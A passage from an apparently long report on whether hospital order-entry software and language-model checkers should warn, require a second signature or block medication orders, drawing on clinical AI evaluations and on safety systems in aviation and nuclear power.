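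Doctors and pharmacists have more training in such decisions than the chemotherapy nurses had, and they may notice different things. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid, 55% of participants identified a documented allergy, and physicians were more likely to do so than nurses. But participants typically completed only one of the seven steps in a double check, with no significant difference between professions. Expertise may therefore help an approver judge an order without making the approver more thorough.

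The errors that reach an approver are also likely to be harder to catch than those in the nursing studies. A doctor who types 50 units of insulin instead of 5 will often correct it when the block appears, without asking anyone. Most doctors who request approval believe their order is right. Some will have a true exception, and others will have misunderstood the case, which a fresh calculation may not reveal. If the approver hears only the first doctor's explanation, dependence could be higher than it was among the nurses.

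Hospitals can reduce loafing more easily in approvals than in bedside checks, because approvals are fewer and the software records who made each one. In the monitoring experiment, people worked harder when they expected feedback on their own performance. A hospital could tell approvers each month which of their decisions reviewers later judged wrong. The feedback would need to include wrong refusals, or approvers would learn that refusing is always safer for them.

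The main results of the nursing studies show how many errors nurses caught or missed, not how often they rejected correct doses. A checker who rejected every dose would have had a perfect detection rate. This omission is serious for blocked orders, because a patient whose order is wrongly refused may be the kind of exception the hospital allowed overrides for. The planned expert review of approvals and rejections in the Saudi allergy system would measure both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, if its results are published.

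A simulation could measure how well a second person catches unsound orders. Researchers could give approvers a mix of sound and unsound requests, some from senior colleagues and some from junior ones, and hide the proposed dose from half of the approvers until they had entered their own. With a few hundred requests, they could estimate how many unsound orders get through, how many patients wait for a drug they should have had, and how much each number changes with the requester's rank and with seeing the proposed dose first.

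## How accurate must a checker be before it blocks?

A checker flags orders that are more likely than others to be harmful, but it can't prove that any particular order is. The hospital decides what the software does with a flagged order, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of when the software should block it.

### Expected harm per flagged order

Let *p* be the chance that a flagged order is harmful, which is the checker's positive predictive value. Let *H* be the harm of letting a harmful order through and *D* the harm of stopping a correct one, measured on the same scale.

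An absolute hard stop lets no harmful order through, so all the harm comes from blocking correct orders. These make up 1 − *p* of the flagged orders, and blocking each one causes harm *D*.

After a warning, clinicians drop a share *a* of the harmful orders and a share *b* of the correct ones. The harm comes from the harmful orders they keep and the correct orders they drop.

Requiring a second signature stops a share *s* of harmful orders and a share *f* of correct ones. It also delays the correct orders that the approver releases, and *d* is the harm from that delay.

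| Design | Expected harm per flagged order |
|---|---|
| Warning | p(1 − a)H + (1 − p)bD |
| Second signature | p(1 − s)H + (1 − p)(fD + (1 − f)d) |
| Absolute hard stop | (1 − p)D |

Here is an invented example. *H* is 100, *D* is 5 and *d* is 1. After a warning, clinicians drop 30% of harmful orders and 10% of right ones. A second signature stops 70% of harmful orders and 20% of right ones.

| Chance that a flagged order is harmful | Warning | Second signature | Absolute hard stop |
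|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 14.4 | 7.4 | 4.0 |

When *p* is below about 1.6%, having no alert does the least harm, because a warning leads clinicians to drop too many correct orders. A warning does the least harm from there to about 3%, a second signature from about 3% to 10%, and a block above about 10%. Blocking can be the best choice even when nearly nine in ten blocked orders are correct, because in this example one harmful order does as much damage as stopping 20 correct ones.

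The thresholds depend heavily on *H* and *D*. The next table changes only those two numbers.

| H | D | Warning best below | Block best above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 3% | 10% |
| 100 | 20 | 7% | 34% |
| 100 | 100 | 21% | 73% |
| 10 | 5 | 25% | 52% |

The row where *H* and *D* are equal resembles insulin at 50 units an hour, because stopping it for a poisoned patient may be as deadly as giving it to the man with ketoacidosis. Daily methotrexate is at the other extreme: if *D* is only 1, no worse than the delay of asking a colleague, a block always does better than a second signature, and it does better than a warning once *p* exceeds about 1.3%.

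Second signatures are worth having only if they stop enough harmful orders. If *s* in the first example falls from 70% to 50%, a second signature is no longer clearly best in any range, and the hospital should switch directly from warning to blocking at about 6%. In the simulation trial of nurses, the second nurse caught only about a third of what the first had missed. But *s* also includes harmful orders that doctors abandon because they would have to ask for approval, so it can be higher than the approver's detection rate.

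### Why a good checker can raise mostly false alarms

Suppose a checker has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and one order in a hundred is harmful. Among 10,000 orders, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Of the 2,075 flagged orders, 95 are harmful, so *p* is about 4.6%. In the first example, a *p* of 4.6% would be too low for a block but high enough for a second signature.

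But at five minutes each, 2,075 approvals would take 173 hours. The formulas calculate harm per flagged order, so they do not show whether a checker flags more orders than people can review.

Improving specificity would raise *p* much more than improving sensitivity. If the checker caught all 100 harmful orders, *p* would rise only to 4.8%. With a specificity of 91%, *p* would reach the level at which blocking becomes the best choice in the first example. If only one order in 1,000 were harmful, specificity would have to be about 99.1% to reach that level.

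Hospitals can also raise *p* by blocking an order only when two checkers flag it. Suppose a hospital uses this checker with the one from the start of the report, which had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 94%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both flag about 86 harmful orders and 119 right ones, so *p* is 42%. In practice *p* would probably be lower, because both checkers read the same patient record and a wrong entry can cause both to make a mistake. Orders that only one checker flags could still get a warning.

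A checker can be accurate for one kind of order and inaccurate for another. An average *p* of 5% could come from thousands of doubtful interaction alerts and a few dozen mostly correct alerts about tenfold doses. Hospitals therefore need to estimate *p* separately for each rule they might turn into a block.

### What the formulas leave out

The most serious omission is workarounds, because the formula for a hard stop assumes that no harmful order gets through. Suppose clinicians get round the block for 30% of flagged orders, both harmful and correct, for example by entering a false weight. The block then stops no more harmful orders than the second signature in the first example, but it still stops more correct ones. The second signature is therefore at least as good, however accurate the checker is.

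The formulas also treat *a* as fixed, but alert fatigue probably lowers it as false alarms accumulate, so an inaccurate checker makes its own warnings less effective.

*D* is an average, so it can be low even when stopping a right order severely harms an occasional patient. If 99 patients each lose 1 point when a right order is stopped and a hundredth loses 400, *D* is about 5. A hospital that knows only the average might block the order without providing an emergency route for the hundredth patient.

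Finally, the formulas assume that stopping a harmful order leaves the patient unharmed, but the doctor may then choose a worse drug or forget to order another. A pharmacist or nurse may also catch a harmful order that the software lets through, so *H* should be lower where later checks work well.

### How accurate are checkers in use?

*Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Carli, Fahrni and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 17 studies of drug alerts. Positive predictive values ranged from 8% to 83%, with most between 20% and 40%. Alerts did best when they considered the patient's other illnesses or laboratory results. Sensitivity ranged from 38% to 91%.

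If *H* is 100, these values are high enough to justify blocking most flagged orders. But the studies counted an alert as correct if it was relevant, and many relevant alerts concern a minor risk. If *H* is 10, blocking is the best choice only above 52%, and most of the alerts in the review fall below that.

Checkers that flag very few orders can do much better. *Improving Rural Medication Safety with AI* (2026), a review, describes an Israeli study of software that used statistics to find unusual orders. It raised an alert on 0.4% of orders, and 85% of the alerts were clinically valid, which works out to 34 valid alerts and 6 false ones per 10,000 orders. If 100 of those orders were harmful, the software would have caught at most 34 of them, but its false alarms were rare enough to make blocking worth considering. The alerts were only warnings, and they led doctors to change 43% of the flagged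 orders, so doctors went ahead with at least about half of the orders that had valid alerts.

Language models can also reduce false alarms, at least compared with a poor set of rules. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) tested a system that combines a language model with a drug knowledge base on 100 real inpatient records containing 37 prescribing problems. The hospital's existing rules found 25 of the problems, and 52.1% of their alerts were correct, compared with 74.3% of the new system's alerts. A senior pharmacist working from memory raised no false alarms but found only 17 of the problems.

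The test favoured the new system because the researchers based the list of 37 problems on a second review in which the same pharmacist used the system's own knowledge base. Problems missing from that knowledge base were less likely to be on the list.

### Forty language models on one test

*A Three-Tier Operational Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* reports how 40 models from ten companies performed in April 2026 on PsiBench, a set of 492 test cases. The cases were written by experts whose work is the basis for an annual safety test of order entry systems at more than 2,000 American hospitals. *p* depends on the share of cases that are harmful, which in PsiBench was 63% (311 cases).

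Sensitivity ranged from 81.4% to 100%, and specificity from 6.1% to 81.8%. Three models caught every harmful order but also flagged more than three quarters of the safe ones, so they did little better than a program that flags everything. OpenAI's o4-mini and o3, which were already about a year old, scored highest on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

If a model with the best specificity in the test, 81.8%, also caught every harmful order, about 90% of its alerts would be correct in the test, but only about 5% would be correct on a ward where one order in a hundred is harmful. A model with the lowest specificity, 6.1%, would stop 94% of right orders.

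Models may do better on real orders, most of which are routine, than on these cases. Of the 181 safe cases, 89 came from categories called "deception" and "excessive alerts", which suggests that the designers chose them to trigger false alarms. To estimate *p* on a ward, a hospital would have to run the model on its own orders.

Later tests have found similar weaknesses. *MedGuardBench*, published in November 2026, tests whether models recognise medication hazards for a particular patient. A model trained to write its own audit of each case before deciding caught more than 97% of unsafe cases but wrongly flagged 17.1% of safe ones. When it was trained for longer or given a ready-made audit, the model wrongly flagged 22 to 26% of safe cases. Another training method produced fewer false alarms but missed 12% of unsafe cases.

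A language model might also miss an allergy in a long record. A fixed rule doesn't have this problem, so a rule should compare the drug with the allergy list, even in a system that uses a language model for other checks.

Recognising exceptions matters just as much for a checker that blocks. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested whether 28 models changed their answers when facts about the patient changed. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, scored 53.5% on "activation" cases, where the change presumably creates a risk, and 10.3% on "deactivation" cases, where it presumably removes one. Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, had almost the same scores. Both models are small and well behind the best available in late 2026. A checker with this weakness would keep blocking penicillin after an allergist had shown that the patient could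 take it.

Language models can also help an approver without making the decision. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested pharmacists and a model on prescribing errors from 16 medical specialties. Together they were 61% accurate, and on errors that could cause serious harm they were 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists alone. But only 57% of the problems they flagged were real, so an approver using a language model would still refuse some correct orders.

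### The NHS review

Test cases are usually tidier than real records. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England. An experienced clinician then judged its findings.

The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 patients, and the model had flagged all of them. It had also flagged 12 of the other 71, so its specificity was 83.1%. The positive predictive value was 94.5%, but the researchers had deliberately chosen many patients at high risk. If only 5 patients in 100 had such a problem, the model would flag all 5 and about 16 of the other 95, and the positive predictive value would be 24%.

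The model often detected a problem without correctly identifying it or what to do about it. Its output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), but for only 71 of the 206 who had a problem, about a third. A block only has to be right about whether to stop the order, but a doctor who reads the wrong reason may change the wrong drug.

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors. The model misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of heart drug, three times, once as an opioid. Far more often, it misjudged the context. One patient was taking ramipril, a blood pressure drug, as two tablets of 2.5 and 1.25 milligrams. The model flagged this as a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet. But the intended dose was 3.75 milligrams, which no single tablet provides, so a block based on that judgement would have stopped a correct prescription.

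Another patient was a frail woman of 80 who had stopped four heart drugs nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all of them, which the clinician considered inappropriate at her stage of life. The model's mean score was 0.65 out of 1 for patients on 15 or more drugs and 0.83 for those on fewer than five. A single specificity for all patients would hide this difference, and blocks would be least reliable for the patients with the most complicated treatment.

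The clinician saw the model's answers while judging them, which probably made the clinician more likely to agree with them. The researchers therefore ran the model ten times on each patient. It flagged patients it had flagged the first time in 96.4% of the repeat runs, but left the other patients unflagged again in only 62.9%. If the repeat runs are a better guide, the specificity was nearer 63% than 83%.

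This inconsistency matters more for a block than for a warning. If a doctor renews the same correct prescription every month, the software could allow it in March and block it in April, with no change in the patient. A hospital could run the model several times and block only if every run flags the order, but that can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

### Red alerts in Nairobi

The most extensive evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship, and usually works alone. In 2019–2020 Penda introduced rule-based reminders for some common conditions. Within a year, while other quality work was also under way, adherence to guidelines rose from about 40%, the national level, to over 90%. But the rules covered too few of the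 situations clinicians faced.

Penda then built AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the drugs, the software sends the notes to the model, which returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow is advice that the clinician can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but need not obey, so it is a soft stop.

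Penda had to adjust the thresholds repeatedly. At first, the model gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another, because the software sent the unfinished next section to the model. If red alerts had blocked the clinician, this fault could have trapped them on the screen.

From January to April 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 of them without knowing who had used the tool. From March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study, and several authors worked there.

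For clinicians without the tool, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording alerts but not displaying them. Penda could therefore compare the share of visits in each group that ended with a red alert unresolved, or "left in red". In the first weeks the share was 35 to 40% in both groups, so displaying the alerts had changed little. Penda then fixed technical delays, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. In the formulas, *a* would have started close to zero and risen a great deal without any block.

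Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first alert in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, but not in the other group.

The alert colours did correspond to the quality of care. The table shows how often the physicians found an error in a category, by the colour of the last alert in that category.

| Last alert | Diagnosis errors | Treatment errors | Errors in tests ordered |
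|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

A red alert for treatment was only a moderately strong sign of an error. Its *p* of 68% looks high enough for a block, but the physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits. They counted any clinically meaningful flaw in the plan, including missing advice to the patient, whether or not it was the flaw in the alert. They also often disagreed about what was an error, with a kappa of only 0.22 for treatment. For tests, a red alert did not help predict an error.

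### Two deaths

Korom and colleagues write that correct use of AI Consult could potentially have prevented both deaths they reviewed, but the case details don't show that two clinicians read a red alert and dismissed it.

One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate. The model produced several red alerts about examining the heart and lungs more closely, but the clinician was in the group without the tool and never saw them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The clinician had the tool, and the model recommended rechecking the breathing and giving oxygen. This happened early in the study, when the software did not display red alerts reliably or record whether anyone had acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts.

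The deaths are therefore evidence that the model can recognise a dangerously ill patient, but they don't show whether a block would have worked better than a visible warning.

The study recorded 12 safety reports. In three, the tool failed to suggest a safer course, including for a woman who received an unsuitable drug early in pregnancy. Blocking on red protects patients only when the model detects the danger. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

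### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without it from April to July 2025. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

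Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment may have reversed the result because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another 90 did and 585 did not.

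Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR story, reports an adjusted 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The raw counts show no decrease. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers had planned this trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it makes a very large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a modest one.

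Reviewers of the notes were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. Some of this improvement may reflect better documentation of the same care, since the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. Antibiotic prescribing for fever did not measurably change.

Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice safe and appropriate in 91.8% and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers judged the clinician's response justified in only 28.4%. Reviewers in the Harvard studies had approved a much larger share of overrides, so the case for trusting clinicians over the software is weaker here.

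### What would blocking on red have done?

Nearly all the advice was sound, and clinicians often ignored at least part of it, so a block might have led many of them to make better decisions. This is the best argument for a measure firmer than Penda's pop-up.

But it would have interrupted many visits. During the first study, the 15 clinics had about 660 eligible visits a day. If every clinician had used the tool, 230 to 300 of them would have begun with a red alert. Even at the end of the study, about 130 visits a day would have remained red after the clinician had seen the advice. If each had needed a second signature that took five minutes to get, approvers would have spent about 11 hours a day on them. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

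A block would have made some clinicians follow bad advice or find a way around it. If the 4.2% from the trial applied to the visits that began in red, clinicians would have been under pressure to do something unsafe or inappropriate for about ten patients a day. One clinician complained that the tool gave red alerts for injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. A block could have forced that clinician to prescribe tablets the patient couldn't keep down.

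Clinicians don't reliably reject bad advice, even when they are free to. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, examined 1,469 records from an earlier version of the tool, which gave advice only when clinicians asked. The model made a harmful recommendation in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 records, using the tool fully removed a risk in the clinician's original notes. Clinicians who accept harmful advice they could ignore would be even less likely to resist a block.

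Penda's own staff had rated 100 outputs of that early version and found none unsafe. If the true rate of harmful advice was 7.8%, only about one in 3,000 samples of that size would contain none. The two groups must have applied different standards or reviewed different kinds of cases. A hospital that wants to block on a model's judgement should therefore ask outside reviewers to check the model's accuracy.

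Many red alerts also concerned something the clinician had not done, such as measuring vital signs. Software can block a drug order, but when a measurement is missing it can only hold up the visit until somebody enters a number, and a busy clinician may make one up. For the infant with low oxygen, requiring a second reading before the visit could be closed might have helped, but blocking all further orders could have delayed the oxygen.

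The treatment figures don't show whether a block would do less harm than a warning. With *p* at 68% and the earlier values of *a* and *b*, it would if the average treatment error is at least 0.6 times as harmful as stopping an acceptable treatment, but nobody has measured either harm at Penda. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits in the first study, while treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial, so most of these errors probably did little harm within two weeks.

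Penda would therefore have had a better case for blocking a few specific orders, such as a drug known to be unsafe in early pregnancy or a dangerous dose for a newborn. A fixed rule could enforce these blocks if the patient's age or pregnancy were recorded in the software. The language model could still give advice on everything else. Njeri credits it with an important diagnosis in a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. On its advice, she checked his heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. That alert was yellow, so a block on red alerts would have made no difference.

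Such a block can be tested in shadow mode before it is switched on. The software records which orders it would have stopped, and outside reviewers judge whether each was harmful. If they found 90 harmful orders among 100, the true *p* would probably be between 83% and 94%. The test would not show how clinicians would respond to the block, and hiding the alerts can leave a clinician unaware of a danger to the patient, as in the case of the young adult with chest pain. Someone should therefore read the most serious alerts as they appear and phone the clinician if a patient is in danger.

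## What aviation and nuclear power do when operator and safety system disagree

Aircraft designers have had to decide since the 1980s how far software may overrule a trained pilot, and reactor designers faced a similar question decades earlier. Between them, the two industries use warnings, blocks and approval by a senior colleague. They investigate accidents in detail, so we can see what went wrong both when a safety system overruled its operators and when operators overruled a safety system that was right.

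### Airbus limits and Boeing's soft stops

An airliner flies safely only within a range of speeds, angles and loads, which engineers call the flight envelope. A pilot who leaves it may lose control or damage the structure. Airbus (2023) describes loss of control in flight as a leading cause of accidents since the early days of aviation.

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers that move the control surfaces, so the computers can block part of a pilot's command. If an Airbus pilot pulls the stick all the way back in normal operation, the computers raise the nose only as far as is safe. They limit the load to 2.5 times gravity and the bank to 67 degrees, and they prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus* calls these "hard" limits and says the crew cannot simply select the mode that removes them.

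Boeing took another approach on the 777 and its later fly-by-wire aircraft. As the pilot nears a limit, the controls become harder to move and the cockpit gives visual and spoken warnings. Airways, an aviation magazine, describes these as "soft stops" that the pilot can exceed in an emergency.

Some pilots prefer Boeing's approach because they may one day need to pull harder than Airbus's limit allows. Aviation Today (1999) quotes an Airbus pilot from an American pilots' union, who conceded that a very hard pull can damage an aircraft but added that "structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact". Supporters of his view cite a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out at around 5 g, twice the Airbus limit, and landed the damaged aircraft in San Francisco.

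But a hard limit can also help a pilot who is about to hit a mountain. In an Airbus, the pilot can pull fully back at once, and the computers will keep the plane in the steepest safe climb. Without that limit, the pilot has to judge how hard to pull, and may pull too little or stall. The 747 is also a mixed example, because it rolled over while the crew dealt with an engine problem, and then fell. A limit on bank angle might have prevented the dive that required a 5 g recovery.

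The aviation industry has not chosen between hard and soft limits. SKYbrary's *SE040*, a safety recommendation for new aircraft, calls for protection against low speed and excessive bank by "hard or soft limits". Both manufacturers have largely kept the approach of their first fly-by-wire airliners, partly for safety and partly so that pilots can move easily between models.

An Airbus limit is gentler than a hospital's hard stop in that a pilot who asks for 4 g immediately gets 2.5 g, whereas a doctor who exceeds a dose limit gets nothing. For some drugs, a hospital could start an infusion at the highest permitted rate while the doctor seeks approval for more. This would help the poisoned patient who needs insulin at 50 units an hour, but it could harm a patient whose dose was mistyped. If the limit were 15 units an hour, the man with ketoacidosis, who needs 5, would still get three times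 the right dose.

Neither manufacturer requires a second signature, even though another pilot sits in the next seat. A pilot avoiding a mountain has only seconds to act, which is too little time to get a colleague's approval.

### When the safety system believes a false reading

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the report of Australia's transport accident investigators, describes how one of three units supplying flight data began sending brief false values, including for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The autopilot disconnected. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine*, the captain tried the second autopilot while the crew received false warnings of both a stall and excessive speed.

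Two minutes after the first false values, the flight computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker dive followed within three minutes. Flying without the autopilot did not prevent the dives because the same computers still controlled the aircraft, as AVweb's *Qantas Dive Traced To Computer Glitch* explains.

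The computers did compare the three units. If one of the two main angle readings differed sharply from the others, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well against a single false value, but not when another came 1.2 seconds after the first. Airbus had not found the flaw through peer review, safety analysis or simulation when it developed the system. The ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the flaw had changed an aircraft's path. Airbus redesigned the calculation.

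The false values probably arose when the faulty device attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. The San Francisco overdose began in a similar way, with the right number and the wrong unit. A hospital cannot test a dosing rule for 28 million hours, but before switching on a block, it can enter weights that are missing, out of date or in pounds and see what the rule does.

Boeing's 737 MAX had a much weaker defence against false data. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down if the angle of attack seemed too high while the pilot was flying by hand. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A false reading from one sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

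Pilots could override MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, or use the cutout switches to turn off the motor it relied on. But *Employee Grievance Redressal and Corporate Ethics*, an article on the crashes, notes that Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times, and it activated again each time. The Ethiopian crew, who had heard of MCAS after the first crash, used the cutout switches. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the trim by hand, and they apparently turned the motor back on.

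The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew used the cutout switches and landed safely. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit, and he may have helped because he was free to watch while the other two struggled with the controls.

Boeing generally held that the pilot had the final say, but these pilots had to work out what was overruling them while it was happening. A hospital can repeat this mistake if it mentions the emergency route around a block only in a policy document. The block notice should name the rule that stopped the order, show the facts the rule used, and give the number to call. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once each time the angle rises, and never push harder than the pilot can pull.

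Airbus also makes its limits depend on the quality of the data. After a malfunction, the protections weaken in a set order, from "normal law" to "alternate law", and the pilots must keep the limits in mind themselves (Airbus, 2023). Similarly, if a child's weight is missing or has doubled since last month, order entry software could replace the dose block with a request for a new weight, or for a second signature if the drug is urgent.

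Withdrawing a protection can be dangerous because people may have come to rely on it. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the aircraft switched to alternate law. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, which normal law would have prevented, and all 228 people on board died. Since 2020, Airbus has added more alerts and protections that still work in alternate law. A hospital that suspends a block should likewise tell the doctor that nothing is checking the dose.

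### The F-16 system that waits until the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. The US Air Force fitted many F-16s with Auto GCAS, which uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map to predict a collision. If the pilot does not react, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot.

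Auto GCAS had to be acceptable to pilots who fly fast and low on purpose, so its designers ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing crashes. It waits until an attentive pilot would almost certainly have pulled up already, and should therefore rarely interrupt a deliberate manoeuvre. Defence Blog notes that pilots can also override it.

Testers flew about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the system entered service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. A warning could not have saved one of those pilots, who had passed out during a training manoeuvre (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Fruits of Labor*).

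These are the Air Force's own figures, and they count only rescues. To estimate how often the system is right when it acts, we would also need the number of times it interrupted a pilot who was in no danger. But the evidence for each rescue is fairly convincing, because flight data can show that the aircraft was seconds from the ground and the pilot had not reacted.

A dose limit can follow the same principle if the hospital sets it far above anything a patient could need. A ten-tablet limit on Septra would have been "late" in this sense, because it allows every reasonable dose and still stops a dose of 38 tablets. But such a limit misses smaller errors.

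Once the F-16's system has the aircraft upright and climbing, the danger has passed, and if the system was wrong, the pilot has usually lost only a few seconds. Order entry software lacks this advantage, because blocking an insulin order leaves the patient's ketoacidosis untreated until somebody orders the right dose.

### The captain's right to break the rules

The US federal regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR) makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The aviation authority can then ask for a written report.

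An Airbus captain may lawfully ignore a speed restriction in an emergency, but that authority gives no extra control over the aircraft. The captain still can't pull 3 g in normal law, the standard flight-control mode. In RaDonda Vaught's case, the dispensing cabinet let her take the drug, but the law did not protect her. A rule like the captain's wouldn't have helped her, because she was not facing an emergency.

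A hospital therefore needs both a policy that permits overrides and software that allows them. If the policy lets doctors bypass a block in an emergency but the software has no override button, they will have to find a workaround. The permission also needs to be clear, as in the American rule, which states in advance when a captain may lawfully break a rule and what they may have to explain afterwards.

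### How a reactor shuts itself down

A nuclear reactor stops its chain reaction by dropping control rods into the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training manual, *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* (2009), explains how a common American design does this automatically. Sensors measure pressure, temperature and other conditions, and electronic switches compare each reading with a limit. If enough readings exceed their limits, circuit breakers open and cut the power that holds up the rods, which then fall into the core. A power failure also drops the rods, so the reactor shuts down.

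Many reactors measure the same condition through four separate channels and shut down when any two indicate that a shutdown is needed. This way, one faulty sensor can neither cause a needless shutdown nor prevent a necessary one.

The table shows the effect of voting, assuming that each channel misses a real danger 1% of the time, gives a false signal 1% of the time, and fails independently of the others. The 1% figures are invented.

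| Signals needed for shutdown | Real dangers missed | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two of four | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

Two-of-three voting already does well on both counts. NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008) gives maintenance as the reason for a fourth channel. Technicians can take one channel out of the vote for testing and still have a two-of-three system.

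Voting works only if the channels rarely fail together, so reactor designers give each one its own sensors, wiring and power supply. In 2014, two of the three angle sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in nearly the same position. The flight computers used the two that agreed and rejected the one that was right, and the aircraft began to descend. The crew held the nose up with the stick and later turned off one of the data units, which put the aircraft in alternate law. This was the right response, although a hospital would consider it a workaround.

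Hospitals rarely have independent channels. Two programs that check a dose against the same recorded weight share any error in that weight. An independent channel would be another source for the weight, such as last month's measurement, a bed with built-in scales or, for a child, the normal range for that age. None of these is precise enough to set a dose, but any of them could reveal that somebody had entered pounds as kilograms.

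Reactors also combine a warning with a block. In the design that the NRC describes, an alarm sounds as reactor power approaches the shutdown limit. While operators are raising power, the limit is about ten percentage points above the current level, and they have to press buttons to raise it before they can continue. It cannot exceed 106.5% of full power. The limit falls automatically when power falls.

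A morphine limit could adjust to the patient in the same way, for instance by allowing up to 50% more than yesterday's dose. A cancer patient whose dose had risen over months could continue treatment, but an accidental tenfold increase would trigger the block. The rule would not work for a first dose, because there would be no earlier dose to compare it with. If an earlier dose was wrong, the next wrong dose could also look normal, so the rule would still need a fixed maximum.

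### Three Mile Island and the emergency pumps

Once a reactor's protective action begins, it must run to completion. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* applies this requirement to actions that operators start by hand, citing an engineering standard from 1971. A later standard, which the NRC has adopted, keeps the requirement. If a reading briefly returns to normal while the control rods are falling, the shutdown continues. Resetting the system takes a separate, deliberate step.

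The protection system also starts emergency cooling, as the NRC explains. But operators can turn off the cooling pumps later, and at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania they turned them off far too early.

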